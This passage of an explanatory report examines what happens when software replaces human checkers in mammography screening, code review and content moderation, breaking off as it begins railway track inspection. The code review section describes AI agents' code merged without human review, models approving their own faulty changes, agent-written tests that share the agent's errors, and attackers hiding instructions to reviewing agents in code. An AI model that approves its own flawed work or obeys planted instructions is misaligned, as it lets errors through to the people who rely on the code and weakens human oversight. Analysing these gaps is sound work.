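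The saving would also disappear if recalls rose from 3.2% of women to about 4.9%, because radiologists spent about as much time assessing recalled women as reading mammograms. An increase that large is unlikely on current evidence, since recalls rose by about 15% in AITIC and may have fallen in Denmark. The calculation also allows a minute per reading, but the measured average was 41 seconds. At that speed, replacing a reader would save only about 2.2 posts.

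These are estimates of what software could save, not counts of jobs lost. They leave out the time that radiologists, physicists and IT staff spend testing and maintaining the software. In a country with a shortage of radiologists, a centre might use any time saved to clear a backlog, or it might leave a vacancy unfilled, and neither would be recorded as a redundancy.

### Payment, liability and approval

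Medicare paid clinics extra for using CAD software alongside a radiologist's reading, not in place of it. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a 2015 commentary on Lehman's results, Fenton argued that Congress should end the payment. He also wanted large studies of real-world effectiveness before society invested widely in new medical technology.

How providers are paid also affects whether software replaces radiologists. A clinic that earns a fee each time a radiologist reads a scan may lose income if software does the reading instead. A public programme with a fixed budget and two salaried readers for each scan loses no income and can use the saved time for other work. This may be one reason the main experiments in replacing readers have taken place in European screening programmes.

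Liability affects how much of the harm from a missed case the hospital pays for. If the Danish programme had let software clear low-risk mammograms alone, it would have avoided 53,438 readings and 215 recalls but delayed 14 diagnoses. At one minute per reading, one hour per recall and an illustrative $200 per hour of a radiologist's time, that would have saved about $16,000 for each delayed diagnosis. If each delay did $200,000 of harm, the programme would save money by dropping the reader only if it paid for less than 8% of that harm. A rule that made hospitals or software makers pay for more of the harm would favour keeping the reader.

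Approval determines which uses of the software a maker can sell, and a device accurate enough to sort a queue may not be accurate enough to clear scans without a radiologist. The lung-clot software in Chicago had a sensitivity of 90.6% in the results submitted to the FDA. At that rate, it would have missed about 100 of the 1,060 scans with clots that the hospital studied after introducing it. A radiologist still read those scans, but would not have under flag-only triage, in which radiologists read only the scans the software flags.

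European screening guidelines recommend double reading, and the Norwegian researchers understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They therefore treat replacing one of the two readers with software as the largest saving currently possible. But they note that "oversight" still needs to be defined, and that the definition might eventually allow software to read low-risk mammograms alone.

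## Code review records after automated reviewers arrive

Code-hosting sites such as GitHub record who commented on each proposed change, who approved it and when. Researchers can use these records to study whether people review less code once a machine reviews it too, which they can't learn by testing the machine on known bugs.

### What happens in a pull request

A pull request begins when a programmer, or a program with its own account, proposes a change. Reviewers comment and the author revises the code, sometimes over several rounds. Then someone with authority over the code, called a maintainer in open-source projects, merges the change or closes the request without merging it. GitHub's Copilot reviewer comments on the code much as a colleague would, but a human maintainer makes the final decision (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance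 Burden?*).

Teams use code review not only to find bugs but also to enforce shared conventions, teach newer colleagues and keep track of how the code is changing. Some of these benefits go to the reviewer, since someone who has read a change can repair it when its author is away.

Automated reviewers make fewer kinds of comments than human reviewers do. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified comments from 300 open-source projects and found that over 95% of AI agents' comments either suggested a code improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also asked authors to explain decisions, discussed tests and taught conventions. A question can be useful without uncovering a bug, as when a reviewer asks why a feature is needed and the author withdraws it.

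### Automated builds and review bots

Projects began automating parts of review long before language models could do it. Continuous integration software builds the program and runs its tests whenever somebody proposes a change. Cassee and colleagues (2020) found that people discussed pull requests less after projects adopted it, according to *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023). That isn't necessarily a loss, because reviewers don't need to point out a failed test that the software has already reported.

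In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 open-source projects that adopted review bots, an older kind of program that performs set tasks such as checking style or scanning for security problems. After adopting a bot, projects merged more pull requests each month with less communication between maintainers and contributors, and some rejected fewer pull requests. The bots' comments also made maintainers more confident about merging. That confidence is reasonable for what a bot checks, but a style check gives maintainers no reason to trust the code's design.

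An earlier study points the other way. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review when the build succeeded. Reviewing also stayed steadier over the years in projects that built their code often than in those that rarely did. Reviewers may prefer to spend their time on changes that work, or well-run projects may both build and review more.

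### One company's records

Language-model reviewers have spread quickly. Of the 207 projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), 54% adopted them rapidly and the rest gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens after adoption. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

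| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Although the shares fell, people were not reviewing less, because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number that a person reviewed more than doubled, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

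The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the rest without comment.

He and colleagues conclude that automated review replaced part of human review. Coverage did fall, but we can't tell from the records how much of the fall the automated reviewer caused, because AI was also writing most of the code by the end. There were three times as many changes and only one and a half times as many reviewers, so coverage might have dropped anyway. But the company may otherwise have let changes queue, and the automated review may have made people comfortable merging them unread.

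The share of changes that programmers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring. But the volume of changes tripled, so the number of reverts also rose about threefold. Programmers also revert a change only when somebody notices a mistake, so the data would not include a security hole that nobody has found yet.

### Whether reviewers get any relief

Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who started using Copilot's reviewer with others who had not, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. The adopters handled about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each. This suggests that automated review does not simply replace human reviewers, since maintainers would then have less to do.

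The rise in comments is weak evidence that people reviewed code more closely, because the published definition of the measure doesn't exclude Copilot's own comments. The rise in pull requests is more informative. Contributions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while contributions from bots kept growing. Maintainers may also have turned the tool on when they expected a busy period, which would make the tool appear to have created the extra work.

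*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers. 93% of respondents had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, but those who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviewing. This is to be expected when a person still has to approve each change, since the AI's comments add to what that person has to read.

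### Changes that no person is recorded as reviewing

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for fairly popular GitHub projects.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

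In total, 84% had no recorded human review. (The paper's text misstates one figure, giving the mixed share of reviewed pull requests as 40.34% when its own counts make it 31.09%, but this doesn't affect the total.)

Much of the lack of checking behind the 84% figure seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In projects where the dataset had pull requests from both, the figure was 69.9% for agents and 69.2% for people. Among the agents' other pull requests, it was about 90%.

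Reading also leaves no trace unless the reader does something. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they can't distinguish one that somebody silently approved from one that nobody reviewed. By that rule, 61% of pull requests at the company in the previous example would have counted as having no human review at the start, but the real figure was 11%. Someone who approves silently may have read the code carefully for half an hour or just clicked a button. The share of agents' pull requests that nobody read is probably well below 84%. The remaining 16% also needs some caution, since more than a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test.

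Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of 2,860 projects and found that human review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for code that people submitted. Projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then decided that it needed review.

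The next table shows who did the reviewing. It averages across projects for the whole period, so its no-review shares are higher than the latest ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent's pull request is the person who set the agent to work. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of people's. Treating them as an author checking their own work lowers the agents' figure to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Which is better probably depends on the kind of error, because somebody who asked for a change can spot a slip in the agent's code but will find it hard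 to notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

People also seem to choose which of the agents' changes to read. In projects that merge some pull requests without review, they skipped 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, the rates were only 8% to 14%. This looks like an informal version of the risk-based triage that Vercel and Meta have built into software.

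Humans may review more changes without reviewing each one well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. They may have correctly learned that the agents were reliable, but the study favors the explanation that growing workloads made them less attentive.

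*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI research projects, where human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI authorship. It also found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others when busy projects counted for more, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

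### What developers do with the machine's comments

Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations, in which developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Of the conversations that agents started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment. Google's standard for warnings counts any warning that a developer ignores as a false alarm and limits false alarms to 10%. By that standard, these agents would be far over the limit.

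A low adoption rate for automated suggestions may still be acceptable. A human reviewer who writes a suggestion probably cares about it, and the author may have to satisfy that reviewer before merging, but no one has to act on an automated suggestion. If one in six is useful and a few of those prevent serious bugs, the benefit can easily outweigh the time developers spend dismissing the rest. The adoption rate doesn't show how many serious bugs the tool prevented.

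Merge rates are even weaker evidence of the quality of machine review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only automated tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Their conclusion that automated reviewers should support human reviewers rather than replace them may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from these figures. The tools couldn't approve anything, so a pull request with only machine comments may be one that no maintainer was interested in. The share of pull requests still open was twice as large in the machine-only group, which fits that explanation.

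Chowdhury and colleagues also blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of the 98 closed pull requests with only machine reviews, fewer than about a third of the comments raised an important problem. But the researchers did not examine comments on merged pull requests, and those comments might have been just as unhelpful. A higher merge rate also isn't always better, since a good reviewer should stop some changes.

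### Anthropic's review tool

After Anthropic introduced its team of reviewing agents, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, while people still decided what to approve. The 54% appears to include the agents' own comments, so the increase isn't evidence that engineers are reading more closely.

The agents reported issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That rate is hard to compare with the 16.6% adoption rate elsewhere, because a developer can ignore a comment without marking it wrong. One finding was about a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

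Human code review at Anthropic seems to have been thin before automated review. Low comment counts alone can't establish this, but there is also some evidence about what reviewers missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The figure comes from a retrospective analysis described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

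All of those bugs had already passed whatever checks Anthropic had in place, so the figure is an estimate of how much the tool adds to the existing process, which is more useful than a general detection rate. A third is a large gain for a check that costs $15 to $25. But it's not the share of all bugs that the tool would catch. To decide whether it could do without its human reviewers, Anthropic would also need to know how many bugs people catch that the tool misses.

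The analysis also covered earlier code that Anthropic credits to its engineers. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and it may be worse at catching its own mistakes than those of engineers.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. The paper is a position paper and presents no new experiment. It makes roughly three arguments:

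- Agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, more cheaply than people can.
- Having people review what agents write is a dead end. The code looks plausible and its errors are hard to see by reading, so reviewers end up approving it as a formality. They also can't keep up with the volume.
- As agents catch more, fewer defects remain for people to find, while human review costs as much as ever. Monperrus thinks that for routine changes it already costs more than it's worth.

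People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

The records most strongly support the point about volume. At the company that adopted the doubling target, human coverage fell by 21 points even though the load per reviewer doubled. Copilot's reviewer didn't reduce maintainers' work, but Monperrus could fairly reply that this happens when a project automates the comments but not the approval.

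Human review has become only partly a formality. Silent approvals are common, and reviewers seem to get more lenient. But people at the same company still commented on about a fifth of a much larger number of changes, and Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on agents' code than on code written by people.

I would put less weight on the argument about purposes.

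Monperrus cites Microsoft research that found human reviews rarely catch deep bugs and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If so, teams that end human review would lose little protection against bugs, but they would lose the benefits that automation has done least to replace. Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations of each change and that teams could rely more on mentoring and pair programming. But an explanation helps only if somebody reads it, and mandatory review at least gave one colleague a reason to read the change.

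None of these repository studies measures how many serious defects people find after an agent has reviewed the code, and whether human review is still worth its cost depends on that number.

### When a model reviews a model's code

A person and a machine tend to make different mistakes. If the same model writes the code and reviews it, it may miss the errors it is prone to making.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise code and then judge whether their new versions still behaved the same way. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models caught essentially all of their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its attempts and caught every case, while another changed it in 42% and caught none. A company therefore can't assume that the model that writes the best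 code will also be the best at checking it.

A model could also catch every error by rejecting nearly all the code it reviews. This is plausible because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. Anyone choosing a reviewing model needs to know its false-alarm rate as well as its miss rate.

Monperrus accepts that blind spots may be shared and proposes requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change goes through. Even a second review by the same model helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of the combined findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. If each review produces the same number of findings, the second adds about 31% to what the first found, although some of the added findings will be false alarms.

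Different models' errors aren't fully independent either. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Most of those tests were multiple-choice, so the figure may not carry over to code review, but the analysis suggests that replacing both models with better ones could reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share that both models make.

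If the agents decide by majority vote, two that share a blind spot will outvote one that correctly objects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites evidence that selecting by consensus can discard correct minority answers. Requiring every agent to approve, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, would avoid this but raise more false alarms.

Few projects seemed to use independent agents. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed code from an agent's account, and in 94% of them the agent reviewed its own work. Several agents may also fail together if an attacker hides instructions to them in the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

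Tests are a particular weakness because an automated reviewer can use them to check whether a change works, yet they are also the agents' changes that people most often merge unread. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models reflected the models' own patterns of error. Suppose an agent misunderstands the shop's discount rule from the earlier example and gives the discount to orders under $100. It may then write a test that checks for the same wrong behavior. The test passes, and a second agent that relies on the result approves the change. A project with time to read only some of its agents' work might do better to start with the tests.

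## Content moderation before and after cuts in human review

Software checked most of what people post on the large social networks long before language models arrived. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Reading 200 billion of them in a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take more than a million full-time moderators. Human moderators therefore see only a small selection, and cutting their number mainly changes what happens to posts that are hard to check automatically.

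### From score to appeal

A program called a classifier, trained on posts that people have already judged, scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule. The software removes posts that score above a threshold. Posts with middling scores go into a queue for human moderators, along with many that users report, and the rest stay up. The author of a removed post can usually appeal, and a person often decides the appeal.

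Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. The table uses illustrative figures to compare four arrangements. In the first, moderators read every post that scores from 50 to 89 and judge nine in ten correctly.

| | Posts people read | Sound posts removed | Violations left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes from 90, people judge 50 to 89 | 1,320 | 145 | 167 | 85% |
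| Software removes from 90, no people | 0 | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| Software removes from 70, no people | 0 | 300 | 250 | 71% |
| Software removes from 50, no people | 0 | 1,000 | 130 | 47% |

Without the moderators, the platform would leave up three times as many violations if it kept its threshold at 90, or remove about seven times as many acceptable posts if it lowered the threshold to 50. A threshold of 70 would produce more of both errors than the original arrangement. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the platform would need a better classifier to do as well as before on both.

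### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, platforms sent their moderators home because of the COVID-19 pandemic. That decision was unrelated to accuracy, so the change is closer to an experiment than cases in which companies chose what to automate.

YouTube normally sends videos that its software flags to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. With few reviewers available, it could remove only what they had time to check, or let the software remove more alone. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose to let the software remove more, knowing that some of the videos would be harmless. The table adds removal counts from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and appeal counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

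| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

By YouTube's own judgement, at least 161,000 of the second quarter's removals were mistakes, or 1.4% of the total, compared with 0.7% in the first quarter. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the rest had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been 5.7 million mistakes, but that is probably too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Better evidence comes from the reviewers' usual workload. Removals rose by 5.3 million in a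 quarter when reviewers would normally have cleared millions of flagged videos, so a person would probably have left up many of the extra videos removed.

Other things changed in the same months. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, and they may have reinstated more videos than usual. It also stopped issuing strikes, which count against a channel, for most videos removed without human review, so users had less reason to appeal. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a new way of counting appeals from June 2020, so the two quarters may not be fully comparable. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different kinds of videos.

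### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March too. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), the company's vice-president for integrity, wrote that Facebook relied heavily on people to review material about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, and that with fewer reviewers it acted on less of this material. The next table draws on that report, the figures in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), Gizmodo's coverage, and the following quarter's results in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020).

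| Items the company acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Instagram: hate speech | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
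| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Instagram acted on nearly 80% fewer self-harm items and about half as many child exploitation items. Both numbers recovered the next quarter, when more reviewers were back at work. If users posted as much self-harm material as before, Instagram left up roughly a million items that it would normally have acted on.

The falls may be this large partly because people also help to train the software that finds copies. Once Facebook identifies a violating image, this software can automatically remove identical and near-identical ones. If no moderator is there to judge the first image, many copies may therefore stay up.

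The number of self-harm items Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. The loss of moderators may not explain this drop, because the figure had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, mostly before moderators went home. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists later revisions to Facebook's self-harm figures. The Instagram numbers are better evidence because they fell and then recovered.

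YouTube and Instagram made opposite errors with material that endangers children. YouTube tripled its removals and took down harmless videos, while Instagram acted on half as much and probably left up harmful posts. Facebook said it had prioritized the most harmful material, and didn't describe this as a preference for missing harmful posts. It also expanded its automatic detection of hate speech in several languages during the quarter, which is why hate speech removals rose so much. The quarter therefore shows the effect of losing human reviewers only where the company hadn't also improved its software.

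Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring, and it didn't calculate how often people saw violent content or nudity. It estimated only that posts violating its self-harm rules made up less than 0.05% of views. The number of violating posts it missed could have doubled without pushing the figure past that limit.

### Why appeals reveal only one kind of error

A platform that removes a post usually tells its author, who knows what the post said and has a reason to complain. When the platform misses a violation, it notifies nobody. The author has no reason to object, and viewers, who can report the post only after seeing it, may scroll past or may have gone looking for the material. Counting successful appeals therefore reveals some of a platform's wrongful removals but almost none of its misses.

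Other common statistics have the same gap. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first found 95% of the videos YouTube removed. In the worked example without human reviewers, software finds all the removed posts at every threshold, but the number of violations left up ranges from 130 to 500. Facebook (2021) acknowledges that this kind of figure doesn't measure what the company misses.

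Facebook prefers to measure prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content, which Facebook (2019) compares to measuring pollution in the air. The company samples content that people saw and has it labelled, so the sample includes posts that passed every earlier check. Prevalence counts views rather than posts, which makes sense if a scam that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody opens. But it treats a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a suicide video unless the company reports each category separately.

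Wrongful removals and missed violations also harm different people. An author whose post is wrongly removed loses an audience, and sometimes income. A missed violation can harm viewers, people who lose money to a scam, or a child who appears in the material. The platform bears only part of either harm, but it hears far more from authors than from people harmed by missed violations, so complaints alone may push it towards leaving too much up. It can also make wrongful removals less harmful without making fewer of them, as YouTube did by withholding strikes.

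### Reversals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated systems. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The 30% isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, because most people whose posts are removed don't appeal. It also combines decisions made by people with decisions made by software.

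Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of more than 1,800 cases. These cases were probably stronger than average, because the users were determined enough to pursue them outside the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe also accepts complaints about content that platforms have left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre received more than 24,000 disputes of all kinds in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. That rate reflects badly on how the platforms handle reports, but it doesn't show how much hate speech went unreported.

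### Meta raises its thresholds in 2025

After the pandemic emergency ended, platforms kept the automation they had adopted in 2020. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had asked early in the pandemic for these systems to be highly transparent. Five years after that request, Meta, Facebook's parent company, published figures on what happens when a platform changes its thresholds.

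Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would tolerate more speech. It turned off some automated systems, required more confidence before removing a post, and acted on less serious violations only after users reported them. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

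Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to users sharing more of it and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. For the next quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise to the changes alone. By then, weekly mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Many people would accept the increase in violent content in exchange for fewer mistakes. SMEX, another digital-rights group, argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations.

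Meta later began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

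These figures are useful, but they cover only posts that Meta removed. A company can raise its precision by dismissing the people who judge the hard cases. In the worked example, software alone at a threshold of 90 also has a precision of 91%, compared with 85% for software and moderators together, but it misses half of all violations.

Meta has also used language models to take posts out of moderators' queues when the models classify them as fine with high confidence. Mistakes here are missed violations, so they don't affect precision.

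### The case for automating more

Software doesn't always compare badly with human moderators. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. Spending 30 seconds on each of those videos would have occupied about 3,000 full-time moderators that quarter, and they would still have had to find them among everything else. Speed also matters, because a scam keeps gaining victims while it waits for review.

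Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If such changes can raise the figure by about half, the earlier human labels were an unreliable standard for judging software.

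But software can also fail on a larger scale than a single moderator could. For a very brief part of the same quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed.

Reviewing content also harms moderators. Lynda Ouazar, who did the job at TikTok for three years, told Elton that the material included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. A program that removes this material without anyone having to watch it is valuable even if it is no more accurate than a person. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who notes that critics object when people do this work and then object to the lost jobs when AI does it.

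### Meta and TikTok cut their moderators

Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside moderation firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these firms. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

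Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which existing teams had caught. The new systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently beats the current methods.

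In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The expected saving was billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives the target as more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs across the company that spring, a tenth of its workforce. It isn't clear how many of those jobs were in moderation.

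In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports their complaint that the automated systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake, even with a contact inside the company.

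The campaign group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group may have heard about more cases as it became better known.

In October, Meta's software took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, just before a day of demonstrations. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, reports Meta's explanation that its network security system had mistaken a burst of activity from an AI tool for a bot attack. The system was reacting to how fast the account read other people's pages, so this widely noticed error is even weaker evidence of how well language models judge posts.

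TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some of the dismissed workers are contesting their dismissal. TikTok points out that automated systems already carry out more than 97% of its removals. Ouazar answers that moderators protect the public from what the systems let through.

TikTok's percentage is a share of removals, not of violations, so it doesn't settle this. The other 3% of removals could still be more than 5 million videos a quarter. If the software had passed most of those videos, most of them would stay up without moderators. TikTok would have to show how many of them its newer systems now catch.

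### Whether Meta's tests answer its employees

Meta replied to the employees that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true. Suppose moderators make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely used languages and 10 in others. If the new systems make 72 in the first group and 15 in the second, total mistakes fall by 13% while mistakes in the less common languages rise by 50%.

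The gain in violations found is also hard to interpret without knowing what share the moderators were finding before. In the worked example, people and software together find 833 of 1,000 violations. Finding 10% more would halve the number missed, from 167 to 84. If they had been finding only 300, finding 10% more would reduce the number missed from 700 to 670.

Meta would have to publish figures for wrongful removals and missed violations, separately for each language and type of violation, before readers could decide between the two accounts. The old and new systems would both need to judge the same posts, including a random sample of those that both had allowed. Independent reviewers who speak the language would then label the posts without seeing either system's decisions. Meta would also need to define "mistakes" and "humans", since it is easier to do better than an overworked contractor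 than one backed by a classifier, a specialist team and an appeal.

Even that test would miss part of the employees' complaint. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes can do more harm than the one it replaced if each mistake takes weeks to correct instead of a day. To address that, Meta would have to report how long appeals take, how many go unanswered and how many moderators remain.

The best public evidence for the new systems is a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. But it also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect the change, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

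If similar models remove the posts and label the sample, both may miss the same harmful post, and the company will then count it as harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem. Its system samples more heavily from posts that are popular or look risky, corrects for the uneven sampling, and checks the language model's labels against a reference set of posts with trusted labels. For Meta, this set would have to include many posts in the languages where its employees say the software fails, labeled by people who understand those languages.

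## Railway track inspection under a regulator's waiver

American railways can't decide for themselves how many track inspectors to replace, as Meta and TikTok can with moderators, because federal rules set how often someone has to look at the track, usually twice a week on busy main lines. A railway may run as many machine inspections as it likes, but it needs a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, before it can cut the human ones. In December 2025 the FRA offered a waiver to every railway, with terms for when machines may take over some of the checking and when people have to resume it.

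### What the machines measure and what inspectors look for

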